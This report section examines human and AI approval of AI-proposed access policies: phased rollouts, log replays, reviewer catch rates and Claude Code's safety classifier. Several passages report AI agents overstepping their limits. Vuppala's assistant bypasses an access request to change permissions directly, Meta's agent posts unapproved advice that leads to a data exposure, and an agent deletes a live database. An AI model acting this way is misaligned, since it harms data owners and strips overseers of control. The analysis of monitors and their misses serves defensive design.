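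An administrator may not be able to see all the evidence behind a suggestion. Some suggestions draw on alerts from Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection software. An administrator without permission to open those alerts can still act on the suggestion, according to Entra Diff's *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. She would then be approving a response to a threat she can't investigate.

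Microsoft reports that administrators who used the agent completed key tasks 43% faster and with 48% more accuracy. This is some evidence that the agent helps find gaps, but the figures are the company's own and don't measure how often administrators reject a bad suggestion.

An organisation can move the approval into ServiceNow, a system for managing IT work, by turning on a preview feature. Each suggestion then creates a change request with the type of policy, the users or groups affected and the reasons. The agent monitors the request and can make the change automatically once someone approves it. In that case, approving the request also approves deployment, although the approver may think she is only agreeing that somebody should schedule the work.

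An organisation that uses this link should attach the impact evidence to the ticket and restrict who may approve it. It should also find out whose authority the change relies on, because none of the agent's listed permissions obviously covers altering a policy already in force. One permission covers creating policies, but apparently only in report-only mode.

### Who has to act for a rollout to continue

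A phased rollout introduces a policy to one set of people after another. Microsoft's agent can plan one for any report-only policy that applies to all users, if the organisation has at least five groups. It uses each group's size, activity and record of meeting earlier sign-in requirements to arrange the groups in five phases, from low impact to high. An administrator can edit the plan before accepting it. In the first phase, the agent creates a copy of the policy and enforces that copy for the first groups only. The original stays in report-only mode for everyone and keeps collecting data.

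According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*, an administrator must now select "Move to next phase" before each new phase extends the policy to more groups. She can also go back a phase or apply the policy to all the groups at once. An earlier version of the instructions also described an automatic mode, in which the agent advanced on a schedule unless someone paused it.

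The manual mode waits for the administrator to approve each phase, while the automatic mode proceeds under her supervision unless she intervenes. If the insurer's security manager had fallen ill during a rollout that was locking people out, the automatic mode would have moved the policy into the next phase unless the built-in brake stopped it.

That brake pauses the rollout if the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase. In a phase of 300 people who sign in equally often, it wouldn't trigger if a fault locked out all 12 fraud investigators, because they make only 4% of the sign-ins. It also doesn't protect against exposed records, because wrongly admitting people doesn't increase the share of blocked sign-ins. An administrator has to check for both problems before she moves to the next phase.

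Elsewhere in Conditional Access, a policy can still take effect because nobody objected. *MC1507808* (Marcussen, 2026) describes a policy that Microsoft created in customers' systems to make users deal with signs that someone had compromised their accounts. It ran in report-only mode for 30 days and was due to switch on in the week of 28 October 2026 for every customer that did nothing. Microsoft had retired its older risk policies on 1 October, and Marcussen believes that many organisations had no such protection left and hadn't noticed. For them, a policy that waited for approval might never have taken effect. Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat an unanswered notice as an approval, because it doesn't show that anyone in the organisation considered the policy.

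### What the approver needs to see

The insurer's security manager should first see how the new policy differs from the current one, including who gains access (the 12 investigators) and who loses it (the 40 analysts). If a formal comparison has produced counterexamples, she should see those too, each with a person and a claim she can recognise. But none of this shows how much people use the access they are about to lose. The insurer can find out by replaying its logs, which means running past requests through both policies and comparing the results.

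Here is a replay of 30 days of invented logs, with 48,000 requests to view a claim:

| Old policy | New policy | Requests | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | 46,950 | Claims staff, under rules that the change doesn't touch |
| Refuse | Allow | 410 | Investigators trying to open their own team's claims |
| Allow | Refuse | 220 | Three actuaries |
| Refuse | Refuse | 420 | Staff with no role in claims (330) and investigators (90) |

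The new policy changes the decision on only 630 requests, or 1.3%, and the manager can start with those. The change was meant to allow 410 of them. The other 220 are unexpected refusals of requests from the actuaries, who estimate how much money the insurer must set aside for claims and belong to a group inside the analysts' team. The AI system counted only the team's 40 direct members, but Cedar's `in` operator also covers people in groups within the team. All 220 requests came in the last three days of the month, so if the policy had taken effect on the first, nobody would have complained for nearly four weeks.

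Some of the unchanged answers are also wrong. Both policies refuse 90 of the investigators' requests. Of these, 60 were for another region's claims, which the policies are meant to refuse. The other 30 were for older claims in the investigators' own region that have no recorded team, and the head of claims would expect investigators to be able to open them. A replay should list errors separately from ordinary refusals, or the manager might overlook these 30.

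The approver can't fix either problem by approving or refusing the policy. Someone in the claims department has to fill in the missing teams. The head of claims, who didn't know that actuaries were opening claims, has to decide whether they may. If he agrees, the security engineer adds a rule for them, and the insurer repeats the boundary cases and the replay with the new version.

A replay also needs the facts from the time of each request. Suppose an investigator tried to open a flagged claim three weeks ago, and someone removed the flag the next day. A replay using today's data would refuse the request, although the new policy would have allowed it at the time. If the insurer hasn't kept the old flags, teams and job titles, it should mark the answers that depend on them as uncertain.

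Besides the evidence for the change, the manager needs to know which version the insurer would restore if it had to reverse the change, who can restore it, how long that would take and which effects the restoration couldn't undo.

### What the logs can't show

The replay barely tests the investigators' new access because most of them knew they couldn't open claims and rarely tried. The new policy allows roughly 12,000 pairings of investigator and flagged claim, and 410 requests can cover at most 3.4% of them. The 30 days also don't include the annual closing of the books or the next storm. A replay is therefore better at showing where a policy removes access people need than where it grants access they shouldn't have. For requests nobody has made yet, the insurer has to rely on its formal checks and boundary cases.

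Trials on live traffic have similar limits. AgentCore, the AWS service that checks AI agents' calls to tools, has a log-only mode for testing policies. In an example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, a rule lets one agent process refunds of less than $500. AgentCore would block a $600 refund in enforce mode, but in log-only mode it would let the refund go through and record that the policy didn't allow it.

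AWS sets log-only or enforce mode for a whole policy engine, which can hold up to 1,000 policies. If the insurer switched a live engine to log-only mode to try one new rule, the engine would stop enforcing the others, so the insurer should run the trial on a separate engine. Switching to enforce mode too early could stop every agent at once if the set of permissions is incomplete, because the service denies by default.

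Log-only mode also can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because the new policy isn't yet blocking anything. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products, recalls testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permission directly. Similar workarounds to the new policy may first appear when enforcement begins, which is a reason to start with agents that can do little damage.

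### Making the approval hold

An approval is a poor safeguard if someone can change the policy afterwards, or if the AI system can approve its own proposal. NIST's catalogue already has four controls that deal with these problems for system changes in general:

| NIST control | What the organisation must do | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, configuration change control | Decide which types of change to control, review each one with its security and privacy effects in mind, and record the decision | The security manager accepts or refuses each controlled policy change |
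| CM-4, impact analyses | Analyse a change's effects on security and privacy before making it | She receives the comparison and the replay first |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define and enforce who may make changes | Only the deployment software can write to the live policy |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that different people must hold, and set their access to match | The AI system can propose a policy but not approve or deploy it |

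NIST also offers stricter options, such as software that blocks a change until the approval arrives, or a requirement that two people authorise it.

The surest way to separate proposal from approval is to deny the AI system permission to change access. In Vuppala's design, the agent's connection lets it check who has access but not change it. A separate provisioning service makes changes only on a recorded approval and never shares its credentials with the agent. A prompt instruction not to change access would be much weaker, because a persuasive user or a hidden message in a document might override it.

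When an administrator accepts a suggestion from Microsoft's agent to add users to a policy, the policy applies to them through a new group that she owns. If she can edit the group's membership, she can change whom the policy covers without another approval. The insurer could make someone else the group's owner or require a second person to approve changes to the group.

Each approval should apply to one exact version of a policy. When the security manager approves a policy, the deployment software can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and refuse any text with a different hash. If the engineer then adds the actuaries' rule, the manager's approval of the earlier draft no longer counts. The record should also identify the policy the new one replaces, because the list of who gains and loses access depends on both. If a colleague changes the current policy on Tuesday, the comparison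 the manager approved on Monday is out of date.

Microsoft's phased rollout offers part of this protection. Changing the policy's grant controls, the conditions people must meet to get in, cancels the rollout. But administrators can still change the groups in phases that haven't started, so an approval at the beginning doesn't fix the order in which the policy reaches people.

Approvals should also expire, because circumstances can change before they take effect. Vuppala adds a final check just before access is granted, when the provisioning service confirms that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the resource. The insurer could do the same for policies by letting an approval lapse after a week and repeating the replay before anyone renews it.

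Finally, the insurer needs proof that a person gave the approval. An entry that names the security manager proves little if an AI agent could have clicked "approve" in her open session. For riskier decisions, Vuppala recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check that a live person is present, and recording exactly what the approver saw. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) describes a similar feature that Microsoft has announced, called Dynamic Permissions. It gives an agent only the authority that an approved task needs and can require verified human approval for higher-impact actions.

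### Emergencies and the way back

If the approval process has no emergency route, people will find ways around it. Organisations usually keep a few emergency ("break-glass") accounts and exclude them from ordinary sign-in policies so that a faulty policy can't lock everyone out. Microsoft (2026) has previewed "policy plans", which group related rules under a named owner and shared conditions. If a plan excludes an emergency account, no rule within it can remove the exclusion. This protects the account from a rule written carelessly by a person or an AI system, but not from someone who edits the plan itself.

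Emergency changes need a different approval process. Suppose an attacker is using an investigator's stolen login at 3 a.m. and the security manager is asleep. The insurer could let the engineer on duty block the fraud team's access without approval, provided that the block expires after 24 hours and another person reviews it the next working day. The reviewer should decide whether to keep the block and whether the situation justified skipping approval. If emergency changes become common, either the normal process is too slow or people are using the emergency process to avoid it.

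Automatic rollback can limit the damage when a new policy fails. If fewer than 90% of sign-ins succeed during a phase, Microsoft's system returns the enforced policy to report-only mode. The insurer could add narrower triggers, such as any refusal of an emergency account or a sudden fall in one team's successful requests. Returning to an earlier version usually needs no new approval, because someone already approved it. The exception is a change that closed a security hole, since restoring the old policy would reopen it. For these changes, the approver should choose another fallback in advance, perhaps a temporary rule that admits only a few named people.

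The backup needed to reverse a policy may also expire before the policy causes a problem. Microsoft (2026) keeps daily backups of critical identity objects for seven days under its standard plan and for up to 30 days under a premium plan in preview. In the replay example, a policy that took effect on the first of the month would have locked out the actuaries about four weeks later. By then, a backup made just before the policy took effect would have expired under the standard plan and would be about to expire under the premium plan. An insurer that writes its policies as code can avoid this problem by keeping every version.

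### Changes that can go live without a person

Under CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change to control, so it doesn't have to review every change individually. Some changes only carry out an earlier decision. If a security manager gave a contractor access until Friday, software can remove that access on Friday without asking her again.

It is less clear whether software should revoke access that was granted outside the approved process. The news site SC Media describes a new feature from the identity software company Okta that can detect unauthorised access changes and revoke them in real time. A good argument for this is that nobody approved the access, so removing it restores a state that somebody did approve. Also, an attacker who has just given himself permission to open claims can copy thousands of them before the security manager reads an alert.

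But access can be legitimate without an approval record. Suppose an engineer gives a contractor access to the claims database during an outage at 2 a.m. and plans to fill in the ticket afterwards. The software revokes the access within seconds, then revokes it again when the engineer restores it, and the outage continues. An attacker could also delete approval records, which might make the software revoke the access of people who need it. SC Media gives no figures for how often Okta's feature makes mistakes, so the insurer would have to measure this itself, preferably by first running the feature in report-only mode.

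The need for human approval also depends on how the software identifies unauthorised access. If it compares each permission with a list of approvals, anyone can check the result. If it predicts from someone's behaviour that a permission is suspicious, the insurer has more reason to ask a person before making the removal permanent. In either case, the software could suspend the permission instead of deleting it and notify both the person who lost it and the person who granted it. Limiting the number of suspensions per hour would reduce the damage from a faulty list of approvals. The engineer also needs a quick way to register an emergency grant so that the software can recognise it.

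Microsoft's newer agents divide the work in a similar way. Guardian Agents, which help security teams investigate risks from other AI agents, can recommend containment or apply it themselves. The Identity Risk Reduction Agent, which proposes sign-in policies, needs an administrator's approval to create one, even in report-only mode, and does not change existing policies. This difference makes sense when containment briefly restricts a single program and a new policy affects everyone it covers. But if the program pays claims and a Guardian Agent wrongly stops it on a Friday evening, customers may wait until Monday for their money unless someone is on duty to restart it.

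## Do human approvers catch AI's mistakes?

The insurer's safeguards rely on the security manager noticing when a proposal is wrong. Nobody appears to have published data on how often administrators catch mistakes in AI-written access policies, and AutoCedar's developers didn't test it with human reviewers. The nearest evidence comes from managers who review existing access, programmers who approve the actions of AI coding agents, and experiments on how people use automated advice.

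### What happens in access reviews

For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov used interviews to find out why access reviews are difficult. Reviews happen often, cover large numbers of technically complex permissions and include exceptional cases. To judge whether someone should keep a permission, a reviewer has to know the person's job, their other access and the history of the policy. The researchers designed a new interface based on these findings and compared it with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. It made reviewing more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

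Reviewers also have more to lose by refusing than by approving. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) points out that removing access can reduce productivity, which makes approval the easier answer. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger et al., 2024) notes that people quickly notice a wrong removal and the reviewer alone takes the blame. A wrong approval isn't immediately visible, and the reviewer shares responsibility for it with everyone who approved the same access in earlier years.

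It isn't clear how many excessive permissions survive review, because the published figures conflict. Baumer and colleagues asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and their estimates averaged 22.8%. They contrast this with a real review in which, they report, managers revoked only 1.2% of permissions. Kern (2026), whose dissertation includes the study they cite, reports that reviewers at a large telecommunications company approved permissions in 93.9% of 71,464 decisions, so they removed about 6%. If the experts' estimate held for that company, its reviewers removed at most 27% of the excessive permissions by Kern's figure, or 5% by Baumer and colleagues' figure. However, the company may have had fewer excessive permissions than the experts' estimate suggests.

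At least some of the company's approvals were wrong. The researchers trained a model on each reviewer's past decisions, then had the other reviewers' models vote on each permission that reviewer had approved. In the part of the data they tested, the votes cast doubt on 33 approvals, and the company's experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. The method can't show the total number of mistakes, because it finds only approvals that conflict with other reviewers' past decisions.

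### What an approval rate can't show

Programmers also approve most of what AI proposes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

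A 97% approval rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that people approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 3% of commands deserved refusal, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users find more errors in them either, since people may reject a sound plan because they want to do something else.

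Suppose the insurer's AI system makes 1,000 proposals a month and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. The table shows the results for four reviewers who never refuse a good proposal:

| Share of errors caught | Errors let through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 98.8% |
| 30% | 14 | 99.4% |
| 14% | about 17 | 99.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 99.9% |

An auditor could hardly tell the first two reviewers apart by their approval rates, although one lets through nearly twice as many errors as the other. A manager who rejected 20 proposals at random would have a 98% approval rate, the same as a perfect reviewer, but would usually catch no errors. The insurer therefore needs to know the catch rate, which also largely determines whether a review is worth its cost.

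### Two measured catch rates

Anthropic measured a catch rate by planting errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, between 16 and 19 of the insurer's 20 wrong proposals would go live each month.

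A security manager would probably do better than the testers, who had none of their own work at risk and were interrupted by the prompts during another task. An approver whose job is to review access, and who receives a comparison of the old and new policies, has more reason to check and more information to use. The decline during a session may also be partly a selection effect, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study when it announced that an automatic check would replace these prompts by default.

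People did much better in an experiment by Baumer and colleagues, who work partly for a company that sells access-review software. They gave 102 participants, mostly students with some knowledge of business computing and IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and its three teams. Each participant then chose whether to keep or remove 160 permissions, half of which were excessive. The published averages imply that a typical participant removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions, or 76%, and about 9 of the 80 legitimate ones.

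These two experiments differ in almost every respect, so the gap between 14% and 76% has no single explanation. But one difference, how often errors appeared, applies directly to access governance. The students met an error in half of their decisions, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The insurer's manager, who gets 20 wrong proposals in 1,000, is closer to the testers.

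People often miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is only an analogy for access policy, because an approver reads rules and evidence rather than scanning a picture for a known shape. Still, it is a reason to doubt that approvers would catch the same share of errors in a queue with few errors as in a study with many.

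### When the advice is wrong, and when it is silent

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission means following wrong advice. The insurer's manager would make one if she approved the rule that opens every region's flagged claims because the AI system recommended it. An error of omission means missing a problem that the system didn't mention, such as three actuaries losing access. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier research on both, including a systematic review of software that advises doctors, which found that wrong advice causes errors of commission. The effect depends on how the software presents the advice and how much effort it takes to check. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot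 to think about.

The student experiment gives some idea of how much a suggested answer can influence a reviewer. One group began with "accept" preselected for every permission, another with "reject", and a third with nothing selected. Baumer and colleagues later regrouped the answers by whether the preselected one was right. When it was right, participants removed about 64 of the 80 excessive permissions and wrongly removed about 7 of the legitimate ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 59 and 13. Wrong suggestions therefore made the answers somewhat less accurate, but most people overruled them.

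This may understate the influence of AI advice. A screen that preselects "accept" for everything obviously doesn't assess any particular permission. People have much better grounds for trusting an AI system that is right 98% of the time and gives a reason for each proposal, even when it is wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse on decisions and better on tasks that involved creating something. It also did better when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was better.

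The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models, and few involved anything like a manager's veto over a policy. But the last finding makes sense for the insurer. The analysts' manager can improve on the AI system's proposal because he knows about their storm duty. If the security manager overrules a formal comparison of two policies because the result looks odd to her, she is more likely to make the decision worse.

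### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The insurer could run its own version of Anthropic's test. An internal auditor would take real proposals, introduce a mistake into each and put them in the manager's queue. The deployment software would have a list of the altered proposals and block them from taking effect even if she approved them. The manager should know that these tests happen, but not when.

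The planted mistakes have to resemble the AI system's real ones. A proposal that opened every claim to the whole company would be so easy to catch that it would make the reviewer look better than she is, whereas one that omitted "assigned to their team" would test her on a mistake models do make. The auditor should also plant lockouts, in which a team would lose access it needs, and record them separately, because someone who is good at spotting excessive access may be poor at spotting lockouts.

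A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors the manager catches. If she catches six of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. If she catches 30 of 50, the range narrows to 46% to 72%, which is enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% from one who catches 30%. Planting all 50 in one month would more than triple the share of wrong proposals, which might make her more alert than usual. Planting ten a month for five months would raise the share only from 2% to 3%.

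The result also lets the insurer estimate how many real errors it missed. Suppose the manager catches 60% of the planted errors and, in a typical month, refuses 12 real proposals that prove to be wrong. Then about 20 proposals were probably wrong that month, and about eight of them took effect. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, this estimate will be too low.

Planted errors take time to review, and they may annoy people who feel their employer is trying to catch them out. Using the results mainly to discipline individuals would be a mistake, because a manager who fears a bad score can protect herself by refusing every doubtful request. The auditor should therefore also check a sample of her refusals.

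Baumer and colleagues suggest an easier indicator, reviewers' own ratings of how well they did. In their experiment, students' self-ratings matched their actual performance fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. But the students had no reason to exaggerate, while a manager does if her employer might act on her answer. Her rating would therefore work better as a way to ask for help than as a measure of her performance.

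### What might help people catch more

Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The insurer's manager could review the fraud team's work and the current rules, write down what access the team should have, and only then read the proposal. This takes her longer, and most of the effort goes into proposals that were right, so it suits the few changes that give new people access to sensitive data better than it suits hundreds of unused permissions.

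Explanations from an AI system can make people rely on it more. According to research that Liu and Gao review, explanations reduce excessive reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task. The head of claims can check a counterexample, such as a northern investigator opening a southern claim, in a few seconds, but would find it hard to check a paragraph on why the fraud team needs access. This fits the user study of PolicySummarizer, in which descriptions of the changes between two policies greatly improved accuracy.

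Written explanations may also omit caveats. Okumura gave four leading models data that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. When prompted for academic scrutiny, the models included a caution against drawing causal conclusions in at least 92% of their answers. When prompted for practical advice, they did so in only 7–18%. After a short request to reconsider the causal relationships, the caution returned in at least 71% of cases. The scenarios concerned AI's effects on businesses, not access. But a finding that an account hasn't used a permission for 90 days is also a correlation, and a model prompted to justify removing the permission may not mention that the person was on leave.

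The software that checks Claude Code's actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary because it might lead the checker to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic included the commentary and the results from the agent's tools, the checker did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. A human approver could similarly look at the change and its effects before reading the AI system's argument for it.

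Some evidence supports giving approvers fewer decisions. The catch rate in Anthropic's test fell as the prompts accumulated, and people who get too many prompts find ways to avoid them. In Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5% of active users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Baumer and colleagues recommend grouping related decisions, for example by asking once whether to remove all of a person's access when they leave. The insurer could ask the head of claims one question about what fraud investigators may see, instead of asking about 12 people separately. But approvers can miss a bad item in a group that looks sensible overall, so any item that differs from the rest should remain a separate decision.

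Changing the default answer is easy, but it didn't significantly affect accuracy in the student experiment. People who started with "reject" removed an average of 77 out of 160 permissions, compared with 68 for those who started with no answer. Either default saved time and reduced frustration. Two participants gave the default answer for every permission. An organisation that wants fewer excessive permissions may accept some wrongful removals in return, but more removals aren't evidence that reviewers are judging more accurately.

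Baumer and colleagues also found no significant link overall between review time and quality. Participants took an average of 22 minutes, but the six who finished in six minutes or less did markedly worse than average. A minimum review time could therefore expose people who aren't reading, although some will leave the window open until the time has passed.

If approvers mostly approve because refusing causes trouble, they need authority to refuse as well as time to read proposals. At the insurer, the manager's performance targets shouldn't depend on how quickly she clears the queue, and a colleague who wants a proposal approved should have to answer her objection instead of going to her boss. This follows from what Groll and others say about the incentives in access reviews, but none of the experiments described here tests it.

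A second approver helps if she notices different things from the first. If two people each catch 60% of the errors independently, about three of the 20 wrong proposals get past both. If the second person reads the same summary and knows that the first has already approved, she may catch only a quarter of what the first missed, and six get through. The insurer would gain more from pairing the security manager with the head of claims than with another security manager, as long as neither sees the other's answer first.

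### Could a second model approve instead?

AI did far better than people in Anthropic's test. The company's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that reads each risky command and allows or blocks it. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

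A classifier's wrongful refusals also matter, because one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. Its first stage, a fast filter tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of these actions. A slower second stage then reasoned about the stopped actions and released most of them. But the second stage also released some actions it should have blocked, which raised the share of real oversteps that got through from about 7% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. The test included only 52 real oversteps, so the true figure for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

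In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Access policy often requires the same judgement about what someone has authorised. If the head of claims writes "give the fraud team what it needs", a model has to decide whether that covers every claim the insurer holds.

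In another success Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent selected a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. This check is valuable, but the classifier only had to compare the role with the request. It didn't have to determine whether the person should see billing information.

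The classifier also did better in Anthropic's data from real use, but this evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and an access policy for 200,000 claims is surely such a change.

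Models can also make good proposals worse. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, on invented policy choices. Each choice had seven options and two duties in order of priority: respect a limit that protected one party, then choose the option best for everyone overall. The models reviewed proposals and recommended keeping or replacing them. When these recommendations were binding, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

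Ali then applied a stricter rule to the same answers. Software accepted a replacement only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and that its own choice didn't. The rule protected every correct proposal and repaired as many violations as before. But it also blocked improvements to proposals that obeyed the limit and weren't the best option. On a second set of tasks, which involved choosing public projects, the rule reduced the success rate for such proposals by 51 percentage points for one model and 88 for the other.

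Giving the models an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or refer it to someone else had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model referred any cases. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so their error rates are weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra would do. But an organisation shouldn't assume that an AI approver will ask a person when it ought to.

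The stricter rule suggests that the insurer should let an AI reviewer stop a proposal by producing a counterexample that Cedar's tools confirm, but not substitute its own policy. The reviewer can pass concerns it can't prove to the security manager as questions.

### Errors that both checks share

An AI approver will often receive the results of other tools, and it may not question them when it should. Liu and Gao asked language models to find security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, each with a flawed version and its repaired version. They attached notes from an analysis tool and sometimes falsified them. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, while a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. Across 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms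 never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

AI-written proposals often include assurances, such as a note that only the fraud team gains access. A model that accepts a false assurance without checking it makes an error of commission, as a person would. Liu and Gao found that telling models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having a model verify each claim separately, then showing it the claims that failed, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant. The insurer can avoid part of this problem by having the deployment software run Cedar's comparison itself, so the AI approver never has to rely on another model's account of the result.

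A second check helps less when it misses the same things as the first. Suppose an AI reviewer usually catches 80% of errors, which would leave four of the insurer's 20 wrong proposals. Now suppose the AI author got ten of the 20 wrong by misreading an ambiguous sentence, and the reviewer, which is the same model with the same documents, misreads it too. The reviewer misses all ten of those and catches eight of the other ten, so 12 get through. A model from another company may help, but not if the sentence is ambiguous to every model or the records don't show which team a claim belongs to.

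In one case in Ali's experiment, each model reviewed its own proposals. Qwen's proposals missed the best option in 88 of 96 tasks. Its review corrected two of these and made seven of the eight correct proposals wrong. Mistral's review corrected six of its 92 wrong proposals and made all four correct ones wrong. The tasks may have been too hard for these models, but a separate review by the same model added very little.

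People and models can also make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 if human and machine misses had been unrelated, but they refused six, perhaps because the commands also looked harmless to people. Adding the human check to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

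A good AI filter also makes the remaining human review harder. If it caught 89% of the insurer's 20 wrong proposals, about two would remain among the roughly 980 that reached the security manager. She would be looking for one error in nearly 500 proposals, and people are most likely to stop looking when errors are that rare. She would use her time better by reviewing the proposals the filter stopped, those that raise a question only the insurer can answer, and a random sample of the rest.

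## Who is accountable for an access decision that AI shaped?

Even with good checks, some faulty policies will take effect. Suppose the insurer adopts the role rule, which lets every fraud investigator open every flagged claim. An investigator from the northern team looks up her cousin's claim, which belongs to the southern team, and tells the family about his illness. He complains, and the insurer's board asks who is accountable.

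### Four meanings of "accountable"

The board may want to know who had the authority to decide, who caused the harm, who has to explain it, or who bears the penalty. Sometimes one person fits all four descriptions. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev chose to let Claude Code make changes to a website by itself. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the agent deleted the live site and its database. Grigorev had to recover his own data with help from AWS, and he later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much.

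At the insurer, several people and a supplier share the work, so the answers differ:

| Role | Authority | Part in causing the harm | What they must explain | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner (head of claims) | Decides who may see claims | Didn't try the rule on a southern claim | What he meant the rule to allow | Discipline |
| Policy author (security engineer) | Chooses how to express the rule | Passed on an AI draft that omitted the team condition | How she produced and tested the draft | Discipline |
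| Approver (security manager) | Accepts or refuses deployment | Accepted the rule | What she saw and why she accepted it | Discipline or dismissal |
| Executives | Decide what AI may do and how many reviewers to employ | Gave the manager 40 changes a day to approve | Why they thought the process was safe | Personal liability under some laws |
| AI supplier | None over the insurer's data | Sold a system that drops conditions | How the system works and its known faults | Compensation, if the contract or the law provides for it |

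Several people can cause the same harm. The cousin's illness would have stayed private if the AI system had kept the words "assigned to their team", if the engineer had noticed they were missing, if the manager had rejected the rule, or if the investigator had left the claim alone. Showing that one person could have prevented the harm therefore doesn't clear the others.

The AI system belongs only in the column on causation. It has no authority beyond what the insurer gives it, and nobody can usefully fine or dismiss it. It can generate a reason for the rule, but someone at the insurer has to check whether that reason is true and answer the cousin's questions.

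### The Meta incident

In March 2026, Meta had a security incident that began with a wrong answer on an internal forum. The Information broke the story, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee acted on it.

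As a result, Meta employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), or more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

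Accounts differ on how much the agent did. The Information opens by blaming it for "taking action without approval" that led to the exposure. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, also says the agent acted without approval. These lines could suggest that the agent changed the permissions itself, but Clayton said it only answered a question. The details in The Information fit this, because the unapproved action was posting the answer.

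Clayton also argued that a person could have given the same bad advice. The agent's post carried a label, and the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew they were dealing with a bot. Clayton said nothing would have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had "known better, or did other checks". The Verge countered that a person might have done more testing before sharing the answer.

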